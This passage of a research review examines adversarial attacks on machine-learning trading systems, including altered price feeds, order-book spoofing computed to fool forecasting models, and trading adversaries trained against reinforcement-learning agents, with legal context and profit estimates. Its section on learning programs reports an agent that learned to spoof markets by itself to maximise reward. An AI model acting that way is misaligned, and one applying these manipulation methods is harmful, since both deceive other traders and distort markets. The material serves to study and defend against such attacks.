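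An attacker could sustain the attack by raising each new price slightly more than the last. To add 2 cents to the difference every minute, the false price would have to gain 0.4 cents a minute on the true one. By the end of a trading day it would be $1.56 too high, which is easy to spot. This example doesn't prove that a continuous attack is impossible, because neural networks that also use price variability may have weaknesses that a repeating pattern can exploit for longer.

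Some programs download the last 25 records again for each forecast. An attacker could then send a different history each time, but a program that kept its earlier copy could notice that past prices had changed. An attacker who can't change the history this way needs to know when the program makes its forecasts, or has to settle for fooling some of them. Attackers of video classifiers have a similar problem. According to the survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), they have to allow for not knowing where the classifier's clips begin and end.

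Su and colleagues tested their condition on electricity and traffic data, changing each value by up to 10 percent. On one of the electricity datasets, their white-box method raised the average squared error by 10.9 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the best older method under the same condition. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the trading experiment, but the modest damage is a reason to doubt that a fooling rate measured on separate windows would be as high on a continuous feed. Their method doesn't solve the timing problem either, because its calculation for each moment also uses later data.

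### Later attacks on price models

*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) added a trading simulation, which Nehemya and colleagues had left out, to estimate how much money the changed forecasts would lose. Its convolutional network took 30 days of changes in Google's share price as input and produced a decision to buy or sell, based on where the price would be 14 days later.

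One attack altered all 30 entries by up to $4.54 each, which was the average daily move in the data. The model's error score rose from 4.95 to 18.72, and the simulated profit fell sharply. A second attack altered only the most influential entry, by up to $10.42, and cut profits by roughly half as much. These changes are far larger than the 26.6 cents that Nehemya and colleagues needed on shares of about $1,100. The attacker also had white-box knowledge and fitted each change to a particular window.

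The size of the simulated loss is uncertain. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, puts it at about $200,000. But the survey credits the single-entry attack to a different research group, so its account of this work may not be reliable. A loss of $200,000 also looks surprisingly large because an unattacked model made a total profit of $2,748 in another simulation by Gallagher and colleagues.

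In *Targeted Manipulation*, an undergraduate research project, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a more modern forecasting network, trained on ten years of daily prices for S&P 500 companies. The network uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. The attacks aimed to change the slope of the forecast, since an attacker may care more about its direction than its exact level. With changes of up to 2 percent of a share's median price, one attack doubled the slope between the first and last points of the forecast. The average error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26, so a trader monitoring the average error would probably miss the attack. Even changes of up to 0.5 percent made the slope about 30 percent steeper.

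This attack applies a single change to each day, which avoids conflicts between overlapping windows. However, it uses the model's internals to compute the changes from 300 days of prices at once, so the attacker needs to know later prices before altering earlier ones. That might suit an attacker tampering with a stored price history, but not one altering a live feed.

Neural networks that choose hedges (trades that offset the risk of another position) also seem to be vulnerable. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) found that their losses increased significantly as the attacker made larger changes to simulated price paths. These paths came from a mathematical model of the market, with no live data.

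Gong and colleagues worked on the timing problem directly, though they demonstrated their attack on a system that recognises voice commands, not one that reads prices. They trained a neural network to imitate a slower attack. The network uses the data so far to predict a useful change for the points still to come, so unlike a universal perturbation it can adapt to current conditions.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked forecasts of household electricity use as the data arrived, with white-box knowledge of the model but only a limited store of recent readings. They altered fewer than 10 percent of time steps and reported errors up to 2.42 times as large. They say they chose time steps when the model was confident, but their rule selects those with the widest prediction intervals, which normally indicate low confidence. They also measured the error only at the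 time steps they attacked. Part of the increase may therefore come from picking time steps that were hard to forecast anyway.

The later work supports the finding that small, deliberate changes can mislead models that forecast prices, but it adds little evidence that an attacker could do this continuously on a live market feed. Zeng and colleagues still list transfer between models and performance in real-time financial systems as open questions. Nehemya and colleagues published their code, but no one seems to have published an independent replication of their experiment, and their market data is now more than eight years old.

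## Placing real orders to change what other programs see

An attacker can change what a data feed carries without breaking into it. The exchange publishes every visible order it accepts, so anyone with a trading account and enough money to back an order can put false information into the order book, and the feed will deliver it accurately to every subscriber.

### Spoofing in a small order book

The invented order book from the first section has buy orders for 1,600 shares at $9.98 to $10.00 and sell orders for 1,200 shares at $10.02 to $10.04. Suppose a trader owns 200 shares and wants to sell them for more than the best bid of $10.00. The trader offers them at $10.02 and also places an order to buy 2,000 shares at $9.99, intending to cancel it.

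Many programs measure the imbalance of the order book, which is the number of shares buyers want minus the number for sale, divided by the sum of the two. The table leaves out the trader's own 200 shares.

| | Before the large order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid and offer | $10.00 and $10.02 | $10.00 and $10.02 |
| Imbalance at the best prices | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Imbalance at all three price levels | 0.14 | 0.50 |
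| Size-weighted average price | $10.0068 | $9.9998 |

A program that reads imbalance at all three levels may treat the change as a sign of demand, predict that the price will rise, and buy at $10.02. Once the 200 shares have sold, the trader cancels the large order.

A program that reads only the best quotes is unaffected. If a program uses the size-weighted average, its input drops by 0.7 cents, and its response depends on what followed such drops in its training data. An attacker who knows that a program reads the order book, but not how, could therefore push its forecast in the opposite direction from the one intended.

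*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) notes that spoofers rarely place the large order at the best price, because anyone with a lot to sell might fill it there. Some spoofers use many orders instead of one, which Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) call layering. Mavroudis describes a cruder technique called quote stuffing, in which a trader places and cancels so many orders that other firms can't process their data feeds in time. This delays the victim's information, and the trader doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model.

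The best-known spoofer is probably Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent high-frequency trader. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that he placed $200 million worth of orders suggesting the market would fall, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times, and made a profit of $40 million. He probably had to make so many changes because a spoofer must move the large orders whenever the price gets close enough to fill them.

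### Orders chosen by a computer

Sarao's orders were large enough to influence a whole market. Goldblum and colleagues, who first released their work in 2020, looked for much smaller orders that would fool a particular prediction model. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from the first hour of each trading day in September and October 2019. For each company they trained a linear model, a network with four hidden layers, and a recurrent network. The models forecast whether the price would rise, fall or not change significantly over the next ten seconds.

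The simulated attacker can add whole shares at the ten best prices on each side, but can't remove other traders' orders or change the prices at those levels. An order stays in the book until any trade takes place at its price, and the simulation then treats the whole order as filled.

To choose the orders, the attacker needs to know how one more share at each price and time would affect the forecast. This has to be calculated through the order book, the size-weighted average and the model together. Ordinary software for testing trading strategies on past data can't do that, so the researchers wrote a differentiable simulation, which gives the rate of change at every step. The main difficulty was tracking each order's level in the book. The data lists prices by their distance from the best price, but an order stays at a fixed dollar price, so an order at the third level can be at the fourth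 a moment later.

The attacker then tries to solve

maximise L(f(SWA(x + δ)), y) while C(a) ≤ c

where x is the series of order-book snapshots, a is the set of orders placed, δ is the resulting change in the book, SWA is the size-weighted average, f is the model, y is the correct forecast and L is the model's error. C(a) is the capital required, which the researchers limited to $100,000. The search adjusts the orders in small steps and stops as soon as the model makes a wrong forecast or the money runs out.

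Capital is the total dollar value of the orders if all of them were filled. The researchers also measured cost (the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute) and relative size (the attacker's fraction of all the shares in the book). The average cost was less than $1 because few orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. This average excludes transaction fees, and a single attack could lose much more.

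Here are the results for Ford and Nvidia. Those for General Electric were close to Ford's.

| Company and model | Accuracy without attack | Change from random orders | Change from computed orders | Average capital | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66% | −0.27 points | −18.00 points | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, multilayer | 36.56% | −3.44 points | −29.34 points | $24,055 | 0.4% |
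| Ford, recurrent | 36.40% | −0.86 points | −14.64 points | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15% | +3.32 points | −5.17 points | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia, multilayer | 35.69% | −1.30 points | −8.09 points | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia, recurrent | 37.11% | −1.23 points | −1.55 points | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

On Ford stock, the multilayer network's accuracy fell to about 7 percent. The attack's orders averaged $24,055, or roughly 2,700 shares at Ford's price of about $9. The random orders were worth more than $2 million each time but lowered accuracy far less, so the choice of orders mattered much more than their size.

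The capital and size figures cover only successful attacks. The attack hardly ever worked on the recurrent network for Nvidia, so the $5,327 figure doesn't mean that network was cheap to fool.

Nvidia shares then cost about $180 each, so $100,000 would buy about 550, compared with 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the weak results to the attacker's coarse adjustments, since the attacker can only order whole shares even when the search produces a fraction of one. Their program rounded up any planned order of at least 0.05 shares, which is a small error at $9 a share but a large one at $180.

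### Attacking without knowing the future

The researchers say these attacks pose no real security threat because they rest on three unrealistic assumptions. The attacker would have to know the correct forecast (and therefore what the price is about to do), see the whole minute of data before placing the first order, and have the victim's exact model.

Their universal transfer attack drops all three. The attacker computes a universal perturbation from past data, in the form of a fixed schedule of how many shares to order at each moment and how far from the best price to place the orders. The target forecast is always the same, such as a price fall. To test whether the attack transfers between models, the researchers computed one schedule on the linear model and another on the multilayer network, then tried both on all three models.

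| Victim (Ford data) | Fooled by the schedule computed on the linear model | Fooled by the schedule computed on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multilayer | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The attacker's orders made up about 1 percent of the shares in the book. Two of the six results, linear on linear and multilayer on multilayer, involve no transfer. The other four range from 11.9 to 40.5 percent. The recurrent network had been hard to attack directly, but it was the easiest to fool with a schedule computed on another model. It probably seemed resistant because it was difficult to calculate a useful change from its internals.

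These percentages count only inputs that the victim model had classified correctly and whose correct answer was not already the attacker's target. The recurrent network was right on 36.4 percent of inputs. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the three outcomes, about 24 percent of all inputs were eligible. The best schedule made the network misclassify 40 percent of those, or about one in ten of all inputs. The schedule may also have corrected some wrong forecasts, which the researchers didn't count. They didn't compare this attack with random orders either.

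Universal perturbations of a price feed had fooling rates above 90 percent, but those were calculated over every input, so they can't be compared directly with these rates. Still, an attacker who alters the feed seems to have much more control over the forecast than one who can only add orders to the book.

Limiting the size of the orders didn't weaken the attack much. One schedule fooled a model on 157 of 341 inputs it had classified correctly, while using 3.8 percent of the book. When the researchers added a penalty for size, the new schedule used 0.9 percent and still fooled the model on 123.

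### Why the orders resemble spoofing

Goldblum and colleagues found that the computed orders clustered far from the best prices, and concluded that their algorithm had rediscovered a strategy used by human spoofers. A simpler explanation is that, by the formula for the size-weighted average, orders farther from the best price move the average more. In the invented book, an order for 1,200 shares at $10.00 lowers the average by 0.2 cents, while the same order at $9.98 lowers it by 0.8 cents. Any search for small orders with a large effect on this average will therefore produce orders at distant prices, even if no human trader would react to them.

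One schedule placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders to make the model forecast a fall. The researchers describe this in one place as imitating downward momentum and in another as making the model predict that the price will return to its usual level. The second explanation fits better because sell orders sit above the average and pull it up. The schedule therefore ends with an artificially high average, which the model may predict will fall back.

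### Weaknesses in the experiment

The victim models were barely more accurate than chance, which is 33.3 percent with three outcomes. When a model assigns nearly equal probabilities to all three, a small change in its input can change its prediction. Such low accuracy isn't entirely unrealistic, since Goldblum and colleagues cite earlier work in which profitable models beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. But the results may not apply to a program that trades only on high-confidence forecasts.

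The models seem to forecast the size-weighted average itself, and nobody can trade at that price. The experiment didn't include the execution logic that would have to turn the forecast into a trade at real prices, and it didn't calculate any profit for the attacker.

The simulation replays recorded order books, so other traders never react to the new orders. In a real market, some programs might respond with orders that strengthen the signal, while others might fill the attacker's orders. The simulation also counts a new order as filled after even a small trade at its price. A new order normally joins the back of the queue at that price, so a small trade would often leave it untouched. The simulation therefore removes the order from the book too early, which probably weakens the attack somewhat.

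The simulated orders also appear in the book without delay. At Deutsche Börse, the real delay inside the exchange is only about 12 microseconds, so an attacker in the data centre could easily place an order in the 10 milliseconds between two snapshots. Someone trading through a retail broker would find it harder to place orders on time.

Finally, the attacker would have to know when the victim's minute begins. A program that makes a new forecast every second reads the same schedule at a different position each time, as with the altered prices in the previous section. The attacker didn't have the victim's weights, but the models shared the same stock data and input feature, so this was a grey-box test.

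### Markets in which other traders react

Other researchers have built artificial markets whose traders can respond to the attacker. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, simulated 40 investors and one market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker raised both its prices when buy orders in the book totaled more shares than sell orders, and lowered them when sell orders totaled more.

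The attacker didn't know this rule. It trained a simple model to predict the market's next move from the public order book, with about 70 percent precision, then computed changes to the book that would mislead the model. Some of these changes were impossible, such as removing other traders' shares, so the attacker ignored the suggested price changes and imitated the quantity changes with single-lot orders, adding to one side when it couldn't subtract from the other. Each order was small compared with the roughly 16 to 19 lots at each of the best price levels.

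Across 5,000 simulations of each set-up, the market maker's average profit was 177,000 without an attacker. It fell to 71 percent of that when an agent placed random orders and to 67 percent when the attacker placed computed ones. Median profit fell to 95 percent of its original level with random orders and 92 percent with computed ones. Most of the damage thus came from the extra orders themselves, and computing them reduced profit by only another 3 or 4 percentage points.

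The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the ordinary investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. An attacker who wanted only to harm the market maker might accept that loss, but Miot acknowledges that a profitable version would need more work. The market maker was also unusually easy to mislead because it adjusted its prices based only on which side of the order book was larger. One extra lot in an evenly balanced book could raise or lower both of its prices by 10 percent.

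Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, asked whether traders would go on reading the order book if they knew that spoofers were misleading them. Some of their simulated traders ignored the book. Others used it to estimate the chance that an order at a given price would succeed. For a buyer considering price p, Gu and colleagues, who use the same kind of trader, give the estimate as

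chance = S ÷ (S + U)

where S is the number of recent buy orders filled at p or less, plus the number of sell orders at p or less, and U is the number of unfilled buy orders at p or more. If S is 6 and U is 4, the buyer estimates a 60 percent chance. A spoofer who adds 20 unfilled buy orders just below the best bid reduces that to 20 percent, so the buyer offers more and the price rises.

Without a spoofer, reading the order book was usually profitable and helped prices reflect the asset's value, but it also made the market easy to manipulate. When Wang and colleagues let the traders change strategies in response to the spoofer, fewer of them read the book. Some still did, because its information remained useful despite the false orders. This is a better test than an experiment in which the victims never adapt, though the traders could choose only from a short list of strategies.

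In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated 1,160 trading days with 1,010 ordinary traders, ten of which predicted short-term price changes from the imbalance of the order book. Spoofing harmed those ten and indirectly helped the rest, presumably because the ten had previously profited at the others' expense. The fastest of the ten suffered least. The spoofer was much faster than the programs it deceived, with a delay of 33 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) against at least 21 microseconds (millionths) for them, so the result is weak evidence about a spoofer slower than its victims.

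### Busy and thinly traded shares

Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks through the order book suit only shares with low trading volume, because in a busy market the book could change completely before the attacker finishes placing orders. The opposite looks true from the Ford and Nvidia experiments, where Nvidia had the lower volume and was by far the harder target.

The experiment can't settle the matter, though. Nvidia's price was also about 20 times Ford's, so the effect of volume alone is unknown, and the simulation didn't include the delay that the objection is about. Computing the schedule of orders in advance partly answers the objection, because the attacker doesn't have to compute anything during trading. But if the best price moves while the orders are on their way, they still arrive at the wrong level.

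Gu and colleagues tested how liquidity, the ability to trade large amounts quickly and cheaply, affects spoofing in nine simulated markets. In each, the spoofer repeatedly placed an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid and an order to sell one unit. A market maker made some of the markets more liquid by offering to buy and sell at prices close together and near the asset's real value. Spoofing was much less profitable in these markets and did less harm to other traders. The spoofer also had to return to these markets more often, because a slow spoofer was more likely to have its large order filled by accident.

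Some evidence from actual trading suggests that spoofers prefer less liquid shares. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange in which researchers could link orders to individual accounts. Spoofers there usually chose companies with volatile share prices and low total market value. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) was an early attempt to model spoofers with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to Gu and colleagues, its model instead favoured liquid markets because trades happen faster there.

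These results may differ because the attacks have different aims. A traditional spoofer needs to get other traders to move the market price, which is easier when the book holds few genuine orders. An attacker who wants to fool one model that reads a size-weighted average needs to make fine adjustments to that average, which is easier when the book holds many low-priced shares. Nehemya and colleagues are probably right about the first kind of attack, but the second may work best on heavily traded, low-priced shares such as Ford's.

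### The risk of being filled

In the small order book above, the spoofer hoped to sell 200 shares for 2 cents more than the best bid, a gain of $4. If somebody instead fills the spoofer's order for 2,000 shares at $9.99, and the price drops to $9.95 before the spoofer can sell them, the spoofer loses $80. With these numbers, spoofing pays on average only if the chance of such a fill is below about 5 percent.

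Fabre and Challet estimated this trade-off with data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a small neural network on a million orders to predict how the price of Bitcoin or Ether would move in the next second. They then changed the size and position of an order in the network's input and recorded how the forecast changed. Larger orders and orders closer to the best price had more effect. The effect was generally strongest for orders of at least $50,000 within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price.

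The spoofer's expected cost accounts for four possible events: someone fills the small genuine order, someone fills the large false one, the spoofer has to sell at the market price because the genuine order went unfilled, or the spoofer has to sell off what the false order bought. Moving the false order closer to the current price increases its effect on the price but also the chance of an expensive fill. Fabre and Challet applied this calculation to orders from a few days of trading and reported that 31 percent of the large ones could have spoofed the market. This means a spoofer could have expected to gain from such an order, not that 31 percent of large orders were spoofing attempts.

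The evidence for the price effect is thin. The researchers averaged only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, and they never placed an order in the real market. Large buy orders may come before price rises because the buyers are well informed. If so, a false order of the same size would have less effect. The paper also dates its data to December 2022 in one place and December 2024 in another. Still, it is the most recent of these studies and one of the few to estimate the effect from real orders.

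Bitcoin orders changed the Ether forecast more reliably than Ether orders changed the Bitcoin forecast. A spoofer might therefore place a false order in one market and trade in another, which would be harder to recognise for anyone watching a single order book.

Distant orders have little effect on the real price, so a spoofer who wants to move it has to accept some risk of being filled. The attack by Goldblum and colleagues may avoid this constraint, because a program that reads a plain size-weighted average responds more strongly to distant orders. An attacker could therefore fool it with the orders least likely to be filled. In Byrd's simulation, distance made no difference within the range tested, which also suggests that the risk depends on how the victim weighs each price level.

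Most of the simulations understate the danger to a spoofer of being filled. In the models of Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues, ordinary traders trade one unit at a time, so none of them can sell the spoofer 200 units at once, as a pension fund selling a large holding could in a real market.

Capital is a less consistent limit. Goldblum and colleagues calculate the capital required as the full value of the order, which is what someone buying shares without borrowing needs. Futures traders deposit only a fraction of the contract's value, so they can place much larger orders with the same money.

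### Programs that learn to spoof, and the law

A trading program may start spoofing without anyone telling it to. Byrd replaced his hand-written spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The agent learned that spoofing earned the most. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent had only a handful of possible actions and Byrd had already checked that a spoofing strategy could be built from them. When he penalised the agent for behaviour that a detector flagged as spoofing, it spoofed less and remained profitable.

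Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. They argue that a learning algorithm can manipulate the order book unintentionally, through actions that become manipulative only in a particular sequence, and that conditions on Nasdaq encourage this. (The opposite case, in which somebody deliberately trains a program against a particular victim, belongs to the next section.)

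The US Commodity Exchange Act, which the Dodd-Frank Act amended in 2010, bans spoofing and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban, says in its guidance that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. Byrd suggests that accidental spoofing by a learning program may therefore currently be legal.

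The ban covers futures and other derivatives. For shares such as Ford's, American authorities rely on older rules against manipulation and fraud in the Securities Exchange Act, which also depend on the trader's state of mind. Intent is hard to prove because honest traders cancel orders all the time, but some prosecutions succeed. According to Byrd, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. That settlement was with the bank JPMorgan Chase.

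The European Union's test puts more weight on effects. Article 12 of its Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it doesn't require proof that the trader meant to cancel them. The article covers cancelled and modified orders and mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. A trader can defend an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and complied with an accepted market practice.

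This difference could matter for orders chosen by a computer to fool a model. The simulated attacker of Goldblum and colleagues never cancels its orders, which stay in the book until a trade fills them. A real trader who did the same might not be spoofing under the American definition, although an order placed to deceive could still break the broader rules against manipulation. An EU regulator could focus on whether the orders were likely to mislead other traders.

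## What the attacker must know about the victim, and how the attack pays

Trading firms keep their programs secret, so an attacker usually has to infer what a program reads and how it responds. Most of the experiments described so far skipped this step by giving the attacker the victim's input features. The attacker also needs a way to profit from the victim's wrong forecast, because fooling the program earns nothing by itself.

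### What an outsider can learn

An exchange's public data generally shows orders and trades without the traders' names. *On the Feasibility of Automating Stock Market Manipulation* (Yagemann, Chung and colleagues, 2020) describes the link between orders and traders as opaque even to exchanges, because orders pass through brokers. An attacker who wants to study one program therefore sees its orders mixed with everyone else's.

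Other traders can still spot regular habits. A fund that wants 100,000 shares may split the order into equal pieces and buy one every minute. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) simulates a fast market maker trading against such a schedule, starting from the observation that high-frequency traders in real markets already profit at the expense of slower ones. Predicting the next purchase may be enough to profit this way, but it reveals very little about the model that decided to buy.

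An attacker can learn a little more from its own fills (completed trades). If some program fills a small test order within microseconds every time the best bid rises, that program probably reads the best bid. The attacker still doesn't know whose program it is, or whether several programs are responding.

Shared code is a much easier way to learn about the victim's system. Anyone can download TensorTrade, an open-source framework for building trading programs, and see which features its standard set-up computes. Nehemya and colleagues argue that few such programs are public because traders are secretive, so inexperienced traders may end up using similar models. The download doesn't include the weights of a model that a user trained privately, but the transfer tests suggest that an attacker may not need them.

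An insider could hand over the whole model, along with the trading threshold and risk limits, which are hard to infer from outside. But Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* that a firm may restrict even its own staff from inspecting a proprietary model. They also mention that firms retrain some of these models frequently, so a stolen copy may soon be out of date.

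### Why probing costs money

The usual way to attack a hidden model is to build a substitute. In *The Faults in Our π*s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) describe an attacker who records what the model receives and what it does, adds some artificial examples, and trains a new network on these pairs. In a market, an outsider doesn't know which data the trading program received or which orders it placed, but a broker knows both, at least for clients who take its data. A dishonest or hacked broker could therefore collect the pairs without sending any false prices.

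An attacker who doesn't know how a trading program responds to data has to experiment. Testing an image classifier may only require submitting another picture, but testing a trading program requires either sending a false price, which someone may notice, or placing a real order that may lose the attacker money if someone fills it.

Each test also gives the attacker little information, because the program may have acted for other reasons. As an invented example, suppose a program buys during 10 percent of ordinary seconds and 20 percent of the seconds that follow a certain pattern of orders. A standard statistical calculation shows that the attacker would have to place the pattern about 200 times, and watch about 200 ordinary seconds, to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference. If each pattern costs $5 in fees and small losses, learning this costs $1,000. The firm may also have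 retrained the program by the time the attacker finishes.

### Two attacks on trading agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, a rule that selects an action, such as buying or waiting, in each situation. Faghan and colleagues attacked two such agents by changing their input. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained a second agent whose only means of attack was to trade in the same simulated market as its victim.

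| | Faghan and colleagues | Ataiefard and Hemmati |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees | The victim's whole network and its inputs | The order book, the victim's inputs, each action it takes and the profit from that action |
| Attacker doesn't see | Nothing relevant is hidden | The code, network design, weights and training method |
| Attacker can change | The newest record in the victim's input | The order book, by placing orders |
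| Money at risk | None in the market | A budget equal to the victim's |

#### Changing the agent's input

The threat model of Faghan and colleagues covers the agent's data sources, the input computed from them, the reward it receives and the orders it sends. They consider the reward harder to reach because it usually depends on bank accounts and portfolios. They limit the attacker to the input.

Both victims were deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The basic agent read ten one-minute price records from the Russian stock market in 2015 and 2016, and could buy one share, wait or sell. The other agent used TensorTrade with hourly data from 2020. It started with $10,000 and 10 bitcoins. Its 181 possible actions combined buying or selling with different trade sizes and exit rules.

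The researchers used two standard methods to find perturbations. The first, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step form of the basic iterative method. The second, the Carlini-Wagner method, searches over many rounds for the smallest change that works. The table shows the results when the attacker tried to change every decision.

| Agent and method | Attempts in the first test | Attacker changed the action | Attacker got the exact action it wanted |
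|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, fast gradient | 31,779 | 66% | 50% |
| Basic, Carlini-Wagner | 31,779 | 41% | 3% |
| TensorTrade, fast gradient | 242 | 2.5% | 0% |
| TensorTrade, Carlini-Wagner | 246 | 2.4% | 0% |

For TensorTrade, the third column counts only changes between buying, selling and waiting, a stricter test than the one used for the basic agent. The attack changed the type of action only six times with each method. When the attacker wanted a specific action, the attack usually produced at least the right type, such as a sale of the wrong size. That is hard to reconcile with only six changes of type per method, unless the agent would often have chosen the wanted type anyway.

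Carlini-Wagner is normally the stronger method. The researchers ran it for only 100 rounds to save computing time and had to weaken it further for TensorTrade, which probably explains its poor results.

Occasional attacks on the basic agent worked better than constant ones. When the attacker targeted about 1 percent of the decisions, the fast gradient method changed 280 of the 286 targeted. Successful changes stay in the agent's ten-record history, so constant attacks may have distorted the data that later attacks used.

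For the basic agent, the fast gradient method changed each value by between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the minute's opening price. It also kept the closing price between the high and the low, a rule missing from the attack by Nehemya and colleagues. Some of the Carlini-Wagner changes were much larger. In one published example, the price rose 0.7 percent in a minute, but the altered data showed the agent a rise of 0.02 percent.

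The TensorTrade attack changes each computed feature separately, including two technical indicators that depend on the same price history. An attacker who can alter only prices can't do that, so the attacker would need to be inside the victim's system, after the step that computes the features. A published example raises one of the two indicators, the relative strength index, from 100 to 100.93, which a simple range check would reject because the index runs from 0 to 100.

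Faghan and colleagues also tested a delay, in which the agent receives the previous record instead of the newest one. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or compute anything, and the researchers report a significant effect on performance. They describe a one-step delay as minimal interference, but one step is a minute for the basic agent and an hour for TensorTrade.

To show that attackers could get this kind of access, the researchers cite IOActive's survey of retail trading software. They say that 64 percent of all the applications reviewed used unencrypted communication, but that figure covered only the desktop applications. They also suggest that an attacker could first imitate a hidden agent and then attack the copy. Another version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* by Piazza, Faghan and colleagues, includes an imitation-based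 attack.

#### An adversary that only trades

Ataiefard and Hemmati consider direct access to a victim's input infeasible in real trading. They used ABIDES, a market simulator in which other traders react to new orders. The adversary and its victim could both act every 20 milliseconds from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The three victims were a simple agent, a combination of three learning algorithms, and a program from an industrial partner. The researchers trained the adversary on four days of data, then ran at least 50 simulated days for each victim in each of three market set-ups.

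| Victim | Average reduction in the victim's returns | Average loss on the adversary's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 88% | 17% |
| Combined agent | 74% | 26% |
| Industrial program | 67% | 40% |

Only 10 to 18 percent of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the adversary. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the adversary worked mostly by creating order books unlike those the victims were trained on. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the adversary with an agent that placed random orders. In Miot's simulated market, random orders caused most of the damage that computed orders did.

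The researchers also claim that the adversary used far less of its budget than its victims lost. The two percentages seem to measure different things, since the victim's 88 percent is a fraction of its profit and the adversary's 17 percent is a fraction of its whole portfolio. If both start with $100,000 and the victim would normally earn $2,000, the victim loses $1,760 and the adversary loses $17,000.

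The adversary also had more information than "grey-box" suggests. The researchers say that many trading platforms publish a trader's chosen actions, which may be true of some retail platforms but not of most exchanges. During training, the adversary's reward depended on how much its order changed the probability that the victim assigned to an action. Calculating that change requires the victim's response to the same moment with and without the order. A simulator can produce both responses, but a real market can produce only one.

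The study is still better evidence about ordinary traders than one that edits recorded data, because the adversary had to pay for its orders and the market could respond to them. It shows that an agent trained against a particular victim can do a lot of harm if its spending is not limited.

### From a wrong forecast to a profit

An attack can count as a success in a fooling rate without causing a trade, because many programs trade only on a sufficiently confident forecast. For example, if a program buys only when it puts the chance of a price rise above 60 percent, an attack that moves its estimate from 45 to 55 percent reverses the forecast but doesn't trigger a purchase.

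If the forecast crosses the threshold, the order must still pass the risk limits. A program that already holds as many shares as its rules allow won't buy more. The order must also be large enough to move the real price. In the invented order book from the first section, a market order for 100 shares would leave the best offer at $10.02.

The attacker must buy shares before the program does and sell them before the price falls back. Traders with accurate data have no reason to think the shares are worth more, so they may sell to the program and push the price down again.

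A program that reads false prices still trades at true ones, so the attacker doesn't collect the difference. The victim loses its trading costs, whatever its own buying adds to the price, and any later fall in the price. A broker that sells to clients from its own holdings is an exception, because it may be able to charge them the false price.

An attacker who delays the feed and buys the victim's outdated offers avoids several of these steps. The victim doesn't have to move the market, but the attacker must reach the offers before other traders do.

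#### An illustrative calculation

Suppose one deceived program buys enough of a $50 stock to raise its price by 0.05 percent, or 2.5 cents. An attacker who already holds 5,000 shares gains $125. If buying and selling them costs $50 in total, the profit is $75 on shares worth $250,000.

Suppose twenty identical programs read the same false feed and all buy at once. If price impact is linear in order size, they move the price twenty times as far as one program would. If impact grows with the square root of order size, they move it about 4.5 times as far. The measured impact of large orders in real markets tends to be closer to the square root.

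| | Price rise | Gain on 5,000 shares | Profit after $50 of costs | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 0.05% | $125 | $75 | 40% |
| Twenty programs, linear impact | 1% | $2,500 | $2,450 | 2% |
| Twenty programs, square-root impact | 0.22% | about $560 | about $510 | 9% |

The last column assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker only $50. To break even, an attack that deceives one program must work at least 40% of the time, while one that deceives twenty needs to work only about 10% of the time, so deceiving many programs makes an unreliable attack worthwhile.

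The calculation leaves out the effect of the attacker's own trades. If a single program bought 5,000 shares and the attacker then sold 5,000, the sale would push the price all the way back down, assuming linear impact. The attacker would gain about 1.25 cents a share on average, or $62.50, which barely covers the costs. Holding more shares would reduce the gain, so the attacker's position has to be small compared with the victims' orders.

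The twenty programs also wouldn't all behave alike. Some would already hold the stock, and others would have different thresholds or trade a few minutes later. On the other hand, Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the false demand could mislead programs that don't have the same weakness, starting a cascade that increases the price movement. They didn't test this. (Trading agents built on language models may herd in a similar way after reading the same false story.)

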